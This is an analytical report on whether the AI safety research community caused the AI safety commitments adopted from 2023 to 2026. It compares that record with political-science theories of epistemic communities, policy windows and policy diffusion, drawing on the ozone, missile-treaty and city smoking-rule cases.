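# Do AI safety researchers cause companies and governments to adopt safety commitments, or only supply the ideas?

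## What counts as a safety commitment, and what it means to cause one

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems and a growing number of governments have publicly promised to test systems before release, guard them against theft, report accidents and, in some cases, stop if the danger grows too great. Many of these promises resemble proposals that a small community of researchers had already worked out. People disagree about whether the researchers caused companies and governments to make these promises, or only had proposals ready when companies and governments wanted them for their own reasons.

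Responsible scaling policies illustrate most of the difficulty in defining a safety commitment and what it means to cause one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described them under that name in September 2023. In such a policy, a company states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its present protections, and what it will do if its systems pass that level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with similar policies by December 2025 and credits METR with introducing the concept. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a similar framework, and New York's version of the requirement takes effect in January 2027.

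This sequence shows that the idea was circulating before most of the adoptions and that they kept much of its content. It also suggests that researchers' proposals led companies to adopt the idea and legislators to copy it, but we can't tell from the sequence what the twelve companies would have published otherwise, or whether California would have passed some other AI law.

Even the start of the sequence is murkier than it looks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced the first such policy on 19 September 2023, going by the copy of the announcement in the Longterm Wiki. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) came out a week later. So in public the adoption preceded the proposal. In private it probably did not: Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that Anthropic developed its policy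 together with METR. Publication dates are a poor guide to influence when the proposer and the first adopter were working on the thing together. (METR is also an interested witness to its own importance, which is a reason to want other evidence and not a reason to think it wrong.)

### Who belongs to the research community

In this report, the AI safety research community means the researchers, evaluators, policy analysts and funders, inside and outside companies, who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It clearly includes METR, academics such as Yoshua Bengio, the safety staff of AI companies, and policy institutes such as GovAI, which analyzed the first company pledges in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Its funders change over time. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency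 billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, expanded the community in 2022 and then dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt.

Ahmed and colleagues treat all these people as one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They trace its ideas to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future should count heavily in what we do now) and the study of existential risk. This description is useful for the core of the community but works less well for the several groups at its edges.

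In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that a project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. On that view, someone who studies biased hiring software is a safety researcher. They find the simple view in tension with how people and organisations in the field talk.

Researchers who study bias and other present harms usually call their field AI ethics, and it has stayed separate from AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences into safety, ethics or a mixture, and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. But by the same method, 51% of authors with two or more papers had written about both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also selected papers partly by keyword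 and left out preprints, so their sample differs somewhat from the population at issue here. For example, it would not have included METR's proposal, which is a page on METR's own website.

The separation also weakens closer to government. The senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, both prominent in warning about advanced AI, but also the economist Daron Acemoglu and Alondra Nelson, who directs a laboratory on science, technology and social values. Nelson was also among the four experts who advised California on new AI safety rules in November 2026, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Anyone who defines the AI safety community broadly will count this as the community advising a government and will find its influence almost everywhere, while someone using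 a narrow definition will see less influence in the same events.

This problem is most awkward when members of the community work at the company. If the people who wrote Anthropic's policy belong to the community, saying that the community caused Anthropic to adopt it comes close to saying that Anthropic caused itself to adopt it. The claim is still worth testing, but the test has to specify which people are imagined to be absent. Without METR, somebody else might have drafted much the same document, but without anyone in the community, including safety staff, it is hard to say what sort of company Anthropic would have been in 2023.

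### Four kinds of commitment

A safety commitment is a public undertaking by a company or government to test, limit, secure or report on AI systems, whether voluntary or set in law. A company or government adopts one formally by publishing a policy, signing a pledge or enacting a statute. Recommendations do not count. For example, California released advice in November 2026 that the state should set baseline safety standards and have the power to order a model shut down in an emergency, but it has not yet adopted that advice.

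Commitments come in four kinds, and the practical difference lies largely in who can undo them.

- **A company's own policy.** The company writes it and can rewrite it. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when, as Zhang and colleagues recount, it dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate.
- **A joint pledge.** Several companies accept one text, often at a government's invitation. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* covers the pledge that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. A second round followed that September, and the text in White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) has an expiry clause of sorts: the companies intended their promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.
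- **A government pledge.** States promise something to one another or to the public. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks. In ITPro Today's *AI Safety Summit* the Oxford governance researcher Robert Trager calls it short on details of how countries will cooperate. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* describes a G7 code of conduct from the same week.
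- **A legal duty.** Here a company that fails to comply can face a penalty. Under New York's law, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier AI laws: California, New York and Illinois.

Some commitments straddle these categories. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the binding AI Act, while other companies have to demonstrate compliance some other way. The president and six company leaders signed the White House accord of September 2026, but it imposes no penalties. Its text, quoted at length in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law later.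 The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles launched with several AI companies in December 2026, barely qualify as commitments. One of the principles listed in Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) is that prudence at the frontier is common sense, and it would be difficult to show that a company had broken it.

### The main commitments, July 2023 to December 2026

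| Date | Commitment | Kind | Who took it on or enacted it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Joint pledge | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Slaughter and May |
| September 2023 | White House commitments, second round | Joint pledge | Further companies | White House |
| 19 September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | Company policy | Anthropic | Longterm Wiki |
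| 30 October 2023 | Executive order with risk-reporting duties for AI firms | Legal duty | United States | ITPro |
| 30 October 2023 | Guiding principles and voluntary code of conduct for developers | Government pledge | G7 | ITPro |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Government pledge | 28 countries and the EU | ITPro Today |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Joint pledge | 16 companies, later 20 | METR |
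| December 2024 | Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments | Joint pledge | 17 Chinese companies | Zhang and colleagues |
| July 2025 | Updated Chinese commitments | Joint pledge | Signatories included five new companies | Zhang and colleagues |
| July 2025 | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary code tied to a legal duty | EU, for developers to sign | Zhang and colleagues |
| September 2025 | SB 53 (in force 1 January 2026) | Legal duty | California | Zhang and colleagues |
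| By December 2025 | Frontier safety policies | Company policy | 12 companies, Anthropic among them | METR |
| December 2025 | RAISE Act (in force 1 January 2027) | Legal duty | New York | Zhang and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Revised Responsible Scaling Policy, without the promise to pause | Company policy | Anthropic | Zhang and colleagues |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Joint pledge | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI, with the US president | Republic World |
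| By October 2026 | SB 315 (in force from the start of 2027) | Legal duty | Illinois | American Enterprise Institute |
| 4 December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Joint pledge (borderline) | Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others | Khaleej Times |

### One question that is really four

To cause a commitment, in the sense that matters here, is to make a difference to it. The comparison is with the counterfactual: what would have happened had the community not acted. But a commitment has several features, and a person can make a difference to one and none to another. "Did researchers cause it?" therefore breaks up into four questions:

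1. Did the company or government adopt a commitment at all?
2. When did it do so?
3. With what content?
4. Did it keep the commitment afterwards?

The Seoul pledge of May 2024 shows why the split is needed, because its date, its content and companies' compliance with it need separate explanations. *Global tech companies agree on 'historic' AI safety commitments* (Villegas, 2024) reported that sixteen companies signed on the opening day of a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The two governments plausibly set the date by holding the summit. The content had a different origin. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a contemporary post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the pledge as basically a promise to write responsible scaling policies. Zhang and colleagues find that eight of the eventual twenty signatories never published the safety framework they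 had promised.

A company can also adopt the label of a safety commitment without adopting all of its content. A frontier safety policy (the general name for company documents of this kind) is supposed to tie stated AI capabilities to required safeguards. In METR's own comparison of twelve policies, only nine contain capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have none. Eight of the twelve set conditions for halting development. It is therefore generous to count all twelve as adoptions of METR's idea.

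Keeping a commitment is also a matter of degree. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies' public conduct against the eight promises of 2023. Scores varied widely between companies, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%.

An invented example shows how the first three questions are related. Suppose a river floods a town, and the mayor decides to announce a flood pledge on Friday, whatever happens. She then asks an engineer for a draft. The engineer writes that the town will evacuate the low streets whenever the river gauge reads four metres. Another equally competent engineer would have proposed inspecting the levee every spring. On Friday the mayor announces the four-metre rule.

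The engineer caused the content of that pledge, because with a different engineer the town would have a different rule. She did not affect whether or when the town made a pledge; the flood and the mayor determined that. So people who say that AI safety researchers "only" supplied the ideas still concede that the researchers caused the content of the commitments. That can matter, as it does in the town, where the content of the pledge lets anyone look at the gauge and see whether the mayor is keeping her word.

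If the mayor would otherwise have copied a four-metre rule from the next town downriver, the engineer made no difference even to the content. But if the mayor had been hesitating because she feared any pledge would be ruinously expensive, and reading the draft convinced her that a cheap and sensible one existed, then writing it helped cause the adoption. The second case is a real possibility for AI. METR presented responsible scaling policies as something that could appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry. Such broad appeal might make it more likely that somebody adopts the proposal, which would make it harder to separate supplying an idea from causing its adoption.

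There are three main views of what happened after 2023.

- **The causal view:** without the research community, the commitments would have been absent, later or much weaker.
- **The supply view:** the community wrote down the ideas, but events, politics and imitation decided whether and when anyone adopted them.
- **The interest view:** companies adopt commitments, and shape them, because doing so serves the companies.

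The causal and supply views disagree mainly about whether researchers affect if and when companies and governments adopt commitments. The interest view is compatible with either, since a company might adopt a pledge purely for its own advantage but have had no such pledge to adopt if researchers hadn't written it.

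## The case that researchers cause adoption

The causal view predates AI policy. Political scientists developed it around 1990 to explain why governments sometimes cooperate on technical problems that few of their officials understand. Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal *International Organization* gave it the form that most later writers have kept. The cases in that issue, which range from whaling to bank regulation, remain the usual evidence that experts can do more than supply ideas to politicians.

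### How experts shape what officials want

Haas thought that officials frequently don't know what their state's interest is on technical questions, although scholars in his field, international relations, often assumed that states know their interests and pursue them. A minister in 1985 might have wanted to protect both public health and the country's chemical industry without knowing what either aim implied for the gas in refrigerators. Whoever explained the problem to that minister would have helped decide what the minister wanted.

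In Haas's account the people who do this explaining often belong to an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. They can come from any discipline, but they share four things:

- principled beliefs, which give them a moral reason to act
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem and which policies would change it
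- standards for judging evidence, which they set among themselves
- a common policy project, which they pursue because they think people will be better off for it

Economists as a whole are not an epistemic community, because they share methods but no policy project, though Haas thinks a subgroup such as the Keynesians might be one. Interest groups don't qualify either. Haas says the members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. This demanding standard is hard to apply to people who warn mainly about catastrophes that have not happened, because it is unclear what evidence would oblige them to withdraw.

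Officials turn to such experts when they are uncertain, which for Haas means they lack either the facts about their situation or the general knowledge to predict what each option would do. Even then, it usually takes a crisis or shock to make them seek advice, because institutions run on habit and officials may not notice how little they understand. After a shock, the habits stop working and leaders can no longer tell who their allies are or which course will keep them in power, so advice has more influence than usual. Experts sometimes cause the shock themselves by publishing a finding that reaches the news.

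Haas concedes that officials often ask for advice to justify decisions they have already made. But he argues that experts consulted for political reasons can still move a policy towards goals the politicians never had in mind. If he is right, AI safety researchers could have made a difference even when a government consulted them for selfish reasons.

Haas puts so much weight on jobs because advice can lapse when a crisis passes, whereas experts who take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats go on shaping decisions after others have lost interest. He calls this "political infiltration", and doesn't mean it as an insult. In *Policy Knowledge Epistemic Communities* (2001) he says that for its ideas to spread and last, a community must persuade others, build influence inside the institutions that matter, and keep that influence over time. Keeping influence is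 easier than it sounds, because organisations rarely reconsider old choices. For example, Haas describes how the Norwegian oil ministry in the 1970s gave offshore rigs the same safety regulations it had earlier given oil tankers, so the people who wrote the tanker rules unintentionally determined the rig rules as well.

*Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (Adler and Haas, 1992), the closing article of the special issue, divides the life of a policy into four stages. Experts frame a problem and devise a response (innovation), the response spreads to other countries (diffusion), governments choose it over the alternatives (selection), and it survives afterwards (persistence). Adler and Haas claim that epistemic communities have influence at every stage.

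They claim less influence for the communities over selection than over innovation, though. They describe the communities as "sources" of innovation but only as "catalysts" in the political processes that lead to selection, and they add that new international arrangements may depend on how far states use their power on the experts' behalf. Someone who thinks researchers only supply ideas could agree with nearly all of this. The two views differ on selection, and on how much causal influence the word "catalyst" implies.

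Haas also acknowledges that the earlier evidence was weak. Studies of scientists' effects on American policy had found only "slight and transitory" influence. In the same special issue, John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War found that experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. Haas concludes from such work that expert networks influence the form of a policy, but that the distribution of power still strongly affects how closely states follow the experts' preferences.

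### The ozone layer

The ozone treaty is the theory's best-known success. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were common in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. CFC makers and users fought the hypothesis for about a decade. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the gases, and in 1990 ninety-three countries agreed to ban them.

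Haas reconstructed what happened in between from more than thirty-five interviews and from the files of the United Nations Environment Programme and the US State Department. His account in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) runs roughly as follows:

1. Atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers gathered the evidence and took it to governments and to the companies that made CFCs.
2. They persuaded individual officials, and they also gained control of some of the channels through which decisions passed.
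3. The United States and DuPont, the largest producer, changed course. DuPont came out for international limits in 1986, and that November the State Department set out principles for a treaty.
4. Other governments and companies now had to make their choices in a world where the biggest producer and a superpower both wanted rules.

Because of the last step, the experts had to persuade only two actors, whose decisions changed the calculations of the rest. Haas concludes only that members of the community "contributed to the timing and stringency of CFC regulations", though people sometimes overstate his conclusion. He leaves open whether some treaty would have come anyway.

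One difficulty is deciding who counts as a member of an epistemic community. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, Haas's chart of the membership, includes Molina and Rowland but also John Negroponte and Richard Benedick, two senior State Department officials. If the community includes people who make American policy, its influence on that policy is unsurprising. The same problem arises with safety staff at Anthropic. Haas could fairly reply that getting members into such posts is exactly how his mechanism works. But we can't tell from a membership list whether Benedick took up his view because of the scientists or would have held it regardless.

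Other scholars give persuasion a smaller role. Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), argued that the science was compatible with several policies and that much depended on who framed it and how. The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 made precaution look sensible before anyone established what caused the hole. The dates fit her account well. In October 1987, a month after the treaty negotiations ended, the Harvard scientist Michael McElroy told Congress that there was no longer reason to doubt the role of industrial chlorine. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), a chapter of Edward Parson's history of the treaty, also covers major changes in scientific understanding that came after governments adopted the treaty.

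Parson gives a good deal of credit to formal assessments, in which official bodies ask scientists for a single public statement of what they know. NASA and other agencies published one in three volumes in 1986. Experts can influence policy this way without sharing values or lobbying anyone. A government that distrusts campaigning scientists may accept a report that its own scientists helped to write.

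The strongest alternative explanation is industry influence. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, points out that DuPont spent some $70 million on substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s. It revived the programme in 1986, the year it came out in favour of limits, and spent over $30 million on it in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. Many observers suspected that DuPont wanted a treaty to create a market for products that smaller rivals could not match. Governments never seriously considered looking for substitutes themselves, so negotiators relied largely on the companies to judge what was feasible, which gave the companies what Falkner calls "technological power".

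His evidence is strongest for the years after 1987, when governments repeatedly tightened the treaty and companies raced to sell replacements. His account of the crucial change in 1986 is closer to Haas's, since he says industry leaders shifted in response to growing scientific evidence. Even the $70 million can be traced back to the scientists, because the first ozone controversy prompted DuPont to look for substitutes.

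The ozone case is very good evidence that discoveries cause policy, but weaker evidence that advocacy by the discoverers does. Nobody can see or smell a thinning ozone layer, so there would have been no treaty if atmospheric scientists had never studied it. Yet if they had only published their findings, without briefing officials or taking up posts, the Antarctic hole and DuPont's head start might still have led to a treaty.

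### The missile treaty

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) studies strategists who had no nuclear war to examine and had to persuade people with theory. That makes them a closer match for AI safety researchers than the ozone scientists, who could at least measure something.

The theory was not obvious, because defences against nuclear missiles seem only to protect people. But each superpower refrained from attacking because the other could strike back with whatever missiles survived. A country whose defences could stop that weakened counterattack would have less to fear from striking first. Its opponent would see the danger and build more missiles to get through the defences. On this reasoning, both countries are safer if neither defends itself against missiles, so a treaty that limits defences is worth having even between enemies.

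Adler's causal chain starts with the American experts who developed this way of thinking. American leaders used it as a basis for policy, it spread to the Soviet Union, and in 1972 the two governments wrote it into the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In Adler's evolutionary terms, a political process selected this way of thinking, and institutions then retained it and passed it on.

The content of that treaty is hard to explain without the theorists. A politician acting on common sense would have limited the attacking missiles and left the defences alone. It is less certain that the theorists also caused the two governments to sign. Another explanation is that missile defences were expensive and unreliable, and each government was glad of a reason not to build many.

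Adler also found that the arms control community consisted of several factions that shared some common ground against their intellectual and political opponents. This suggests that AI safety researchers could have had a substantial effect despite their divisions.

### Does the AI safety community fit?

A theory about ozone chemists doesn't automatically apply to people who write about AI. Mai'a Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, collected the circumstances in which later studies had found expert communities persuasive. Haydn Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, condensed her collection into five conditions:

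1. The issue is uncertain and politically salient.
2. The community has access to decision-makers and understands them and the other players.
3. The policy field is "coherent": respected numbers exist, the issue involves technical systems, and the community's goals suit the institutions it is addressing.
4. The community acts early, or in a technical phase of policymaking.
5. The community is credible, and is more united and surer of its aims than its competitors.

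Belfield judged that the AI community of the time met all five conditions. But he was describing a much larger group than AI safety researchers. It included engineers, graduate students and campaigners, and its causes ranged from biased software to autonomous weapons. In 2026, the AI safety research community does well on some of the conditions and poorly on others.

The case is strongest on uncertainty. Belfield thought the sense of crisis might fade as AI became familiar, but also that jumps in capability would keep posing new problems, and those jumps have continued. California was still consulting outside experts in late 2026, even with its own law in force.

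Safety researchers also have good access to companies, as METR does to Anthropic, and to governments. However, David Toke and Ronald Krebs, two critics whom Cross discusses, complain that studies of expert communities take access for granted and overlook competitors who are more convincing. In AI, those competitors include the companies themselves, whose leaders signed the White House accord beside the president.

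The fit is worst on coherence. In Cross's summary, experts do better on issues that involve natural systems, such as the environment, than on issues that involve social ones. Belfield replaced natural systems with "technical systems", which helps his case. Part of the AI problem is technical, and evaluators can measure whether a model completes a given task. But the most important predictions also depend on how companies, criminals and armies will use the model, and no respected dataset covers that. Some company policies still lack capability thresholds, as one would expect if the companies had not accepted a common measure. However, the community's main proposal suited its audience, because a company could adopt a responsible scaling policy without pausing anything.

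The AI safety community had a better opportunity to influence policy in 2023 than it has now. Belfield expected this opportunity to shrink as the terms of debate became fixed and the issue became more political. Several American states now have frontier AI laws, so anyone who wants different rules there has to argue against an existing statute. If the theory is right, researchers had their best chance of causing adoptions when no company had a policy to defend.

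Cohesion is the condition Cross cares about most. She suspects that personal ties and a shared outlook matter even more than expertise, because a group whose members trust each other can settle its differences before it faces outsiders. The core of the AI safety community looks cohesive. The 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues describes people who meet on the same web forums, take career advice from the same organisations, forecast AI progress together and enter the same prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues also observe that members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which keeps their ideas in the global debate and is close to Haas's point about posts.

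Such closeness can weaken the community's authority. Cross says an expert community loses authority if its policy goals seem to come from something other than its knowledge. The community's roots in effective altruism invite that suspicion, and Ahmed and colleagues argue that its culture fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge. An official who hears fifty researchers agree may wonder whether they reached their views independently from the evidence or were drawn into the field by a shared philosophy.

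Beyond the core, Roytburg and Miller found a split between AI safety and AI ethics researchers in who writes papers with whom. How much this matters depends on whether the two groups want roughly the same thing from the government. Adler's arms controllers show that factions can win if they do. Safety and ethics researchers could both support testing AI systems before release, for example. If ethics researchers instead tell officials that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, officials hear contradictory advice, and Haas notes that politicians tend to settle a matter on political grounds when experts are divided. Co-authorship data can't show which is happening, because people who never write a paper together may still support the same bill.

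These conditions can't settle whether the community had influence. Cross complains that most of the research consists of single case studies, and a list drawn from such studies doesn't show how many communities met every condition and still had no influence. At most, the conditions make it plausible that researchers persuaded some companies and governments around 2023.

### Influence without persuasion

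Researchers who can't persuade an employer may still be able to pressure it. Belfield also attributes the AI community's successes to its members' bargaining power as employees. He uses a definition from labour economics, in which bargaining power is the ability to harm the other side's interests if it won't agree, while avoiding or enduring harm to one's own. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, made much the same point in 2019, when he said that AI researchers were in short supply and should vote with their feet.

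The clearest example comes from Google. In March 2018, its work on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, became public. In April, about 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles. In October, it dropped out of the bidding for a large military cloud contract.

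Researchers can change a company's decision without persuading its executives, as an invented example shows. Suppose a contract is worth $10 million to a company, but thirty researchers will resign if the company keeps it, and replacing each of them costs $500,000. Keeping the contract would cost $15 million, so the company gives it up, even if every executive believes the researchers are mistaken. Now suppose replacements become plentiful and cost only $100,000 each. Replacing all thirty researchers would cost $3 million, so the company would keep the contract, even though the researchers' arguments hadn't changed.

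Here the experts influence a decision by changing its consequences for the company, whereas in Haas's mechanism they change what the decision-maker believes. Their expertise matters only because it makes them hard to replace. They still cause the decision, because the company would decide differently without the threat. This also fits the interest view, since the company is acting in its own interest. But a commitment made under pressure from staff is likely to be less secure than one the company's leaders believe in, because it depends on the staff remaining scarce, united and willing to leave.

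Even in 2018, Google's staff did not find it easy to influence the company. Within months of the Maven decision, news broke of Google's plan for a censored search engine for China, and two employees complained that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Belfield adds that Google was unusually easy to pressure because it relies on the public to use its services. A firm with a few large clients, such as Palantir, is less exposed to bad publicity.

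Pressure can also come from researchers outside an organization. In April 2018 fifty researchers announced that they would boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms manufacturer. KAIST soon said it would not develop autonomous weapons.

Maven shows that the mechanism exists, but not that AI safety researchers have used it to obtain safety commitments. The signatories were Google employees in general, and they objected to military work. It is also uncertain how scarce AI staff were. Belfield cites estimates of the worldwide supply ranging from 22,400 to 300,000 people, although salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for specialists with little experience suggest that companies were struggling to hire. He expected universities to train many more specialists, which would reduce employees' bargaining power unless demand grew as fast. AI company employees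 tried an open letter again in 2026, but his figures are too old to describe the labour market at that time.

### Critics who agree

Some of the people most certain that the AI safety community causes policy are critics of its influence. In 2023, critics objected that a wealthy foundation was funding fellows in Washington offices. They were describing quite accurately the mechanism Haas proposed, including the posts that experts hold. Haas expects experts in such posts to improve human welfare, while the critics think they displace other experts and other concerns, and object that nobody elected them.

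Supporters and critics of the AI safety community both say that it causes adoption, but their agreement is weak evidence because both have reasons to exaggerate. Research organisations that want donations benefit from appearing influential, and critics who allege that the community has captured policymakers also need it to appear influential. Both sides also tend to rely on the same visible facts, namely who worked where and who paid them. Those facts show that members of the community worked alongside decision-makers, but not that they changed any decisions. A fellow in a senator's office may have changed the senator's mind, or may have drafted what the senator had already decided to propose.

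## The case that researchers supply ideas and others decide

A policy proposal can exist for years before any politician wants it. The political scientist John Kingdon built a theory of policymaking around that delay in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (2013, first published in 1984). His theory offers a mechanism for the view that researchers supply ideas and others decide. Kingdon wanted to know why officials take up some subjects and neglect others. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, he conducted 247 interviews between 1976 and 1979 with people who worked in or around the US federal government.

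### Waiting for a window

In Kingdon's account, three processes run at the same time and mostly independently. People argue over which conditions are problems the government should fix, and an accident or an alarming statistic can quickly settle the argument. Specialists, including academics, civil servants and interest group staff, work on proposals. Politics changes with elections, new appointments and swings in the national mood.

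Policy changes when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, which Kingdon calls a policy window. According to Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, a summary for campaigners, a window opens when there is a new problem, a new definition of an old one, a change of government or a change in the national mood. Most windows close before anyone uses them. A window closes when the crisis passes, a key official leaves, people think the problem is fixed or the effort is making no progress, or no single alternative emerges.

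Attention shifts much faster than proposals develop. Kingdon compares the specialists' world to a primeval soup, in which ideas collide and recombine, and most die. Before an idea is ready for a policy window, its supporters usually have to do what he calls softening up, which means repeating it for years in papers, hearings and conversations until it no longer sounds strange to the people who will have to vote for it.

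The engineer in the flooded town, for example, might propose her four-metre rule at every budget meeting for eight years. At first the councillors think it absurd to evacuate streets that are still dry. By the eighth year they have heard the objections and the answers, and they know which streets she means. Then the river floods just before an election. On the supply view, the flood and the election explain why the town acts that week, and her eight years of proposals explain why it chooses that rule. Her proposals may also explain why no councillor opposes it, which is a larger contribution than "supply" suggests.

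Kingdon's evidence does not fully support the supply view, because he studied how subjects reach the agenda and which alternatives officials consider, but not the final decision. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as a further step, in which officials choose one of several competing ideas and make it formal policy. Experts might have a decisive influence on that choice even if they have no control over the agenda.

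The theory is also very easy to fit to events afterwards. Cairney (2017) complains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that most scholars apply it superficially, and that the flexibility that makes it popular is also its weakness. Whenever a law passes, a historian can find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood shortly beforehand. Cases in which a policy window closed and nothing was adopted would be more informative, but they are harder to spot.

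The three-streams model also fits companies awkwardly. In Washington the three processes are separate partly because different people run them. In a small company, the people who notice a problem, draft the answer and approve it may share an office. Anthropic developed its first policy with METR, which seems closer to a few people doing all three jobs than to three separate streams meeting by chance.

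Even in Washington, someone has to connect the proposal to the problem while the policy window is open. Kingdon calls the people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and they spend their time and reputation promoting a proposal. Cairney says successful ones frame the problem as well as having a solution ready. A researcher who does this has done more than supply an idea, because without her the window might have closed before anyone used it.

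### How smoking rules spread between cities

Policy windows explain single decisions better than they explain a run of similar ones. Twelve companies had frontier safety policies by the end of 2025, and it would be odd if a separate window had opened for each. Another explanation, from research on policy diffusion, is that each adoption changes the chance of the next.

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) uses antismoking rules in American cities to separate four ways that policies spread between governments. Officials learn when they see that a policy worked elsewhere and adopt it for that reason. They imitate when they copy another city because they want their own to resemble it. Shipan and Volden compare learning to a child avoiding a hot burner after watching somebody touch it, and imitation to a child jumping off the garage roof because his older brother did.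 Competition makes officials hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants until neighbouring towns do, because their own town may lose diners. Coercion comes from a higher level of government, which can require, reward or forbid a policy.

Shipan and Volden followed all 675 American cities that had at least 50,000 people in 2000, using data from 1975 to 2000. They recorded when each city first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes. For each kind of rule, they kept a city in the data until it adopted one, and estimated how its chance of adopting in a given year depended on what other governments had already done. They also controlled for factors such as income, education and population, since similar cities may pass similar laws without influencing one another.

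| Mechanism | What Shipan and Volden measured | Result when they tested it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population already living under other cities' rules | Odds of adoption 49% higher for each extra ten percentage points |
| Competition | Population of nearby cities without the rule, relative to the city's own | Odds 33% lower for a rise of one standard deviation |
| Imitation | Whether the nearest larger city already had the rule | Three times as likely to adopt |
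| Coercion | Whether the state had a rule of its own, or had barred stronger or new local ones | Odds 26% lower with a state rule, 94% lower with a bar |

Coercion reduced adoption here because a state rule left cities with less to do, and because the tobacco industry lobbied states to forbid local rules. Between countries, coercion often increases adoption, through sanctions or conditions on trade.

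The table exaggerates imitation because cities also learn from their larger neighbours, so the measures overlap. When Shipan and Volden put all four mechanisms into one model, the coefficient for imitation fell by more than half, and they conclude that much of what had looked like imitation was learning. When they let the effects vary with population, a city of 50,000 had 59% better odds of adopting if its nearest larger neighbour already had the rule. The figure was 34% for a city of 500,000, and the effect vanished at about 1.2 million people. An average city had about a 1.5% chance of adopting in any given year, so 59% better odds would raise that to only about 2.4%. Imitation also faded quickly. When Shipan and Volden used what neighbours had done two years earlier, the coefficient for imitation was roughly half as large, while those for learning and competition fell much less.

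This is a reason not to conclude from twelve similar company policies that eleven companies copied Anthropic. But learning is less likely with AI policies than with smoking rules. Shipan and Volden could not observe officials learning, so they measured the opportunity to learn. They defend this measure on the grounds that smoking rules worked and cities rarely repealed them. AI safety policies have no comparable record. New York enacted its law in December 2025, before California's had taken effect, so New York's officials could have learned how to get such a law passed but not what it would do.

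An explanation based on competition applies more easily. A company that delays a product for extra testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and a joint pledge reduces that fear because the rivals sign on the same day. This could explain why companies signed commitments together in Seoul that they had not made separately, whatever their executives thought of the research.

The smoking studies also contain some evidence for the causal view. Cities where more people worked in health services were more likely to adopt the rules, even after the controls. In Shipan and Volden's *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), the same two political scientists studied whether city rules lead to state ones. According to the Ford School's *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical*, they do in states with professional legislatures and strong health advocacy networks. Diffusion therefore isn't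 simply an alternative to expert influence, since policies may spread further where experts and advocates are organised. (A nurse on a city council is not a tobacco researcher, of course, and places that employ many nurses may differ in other ways.)

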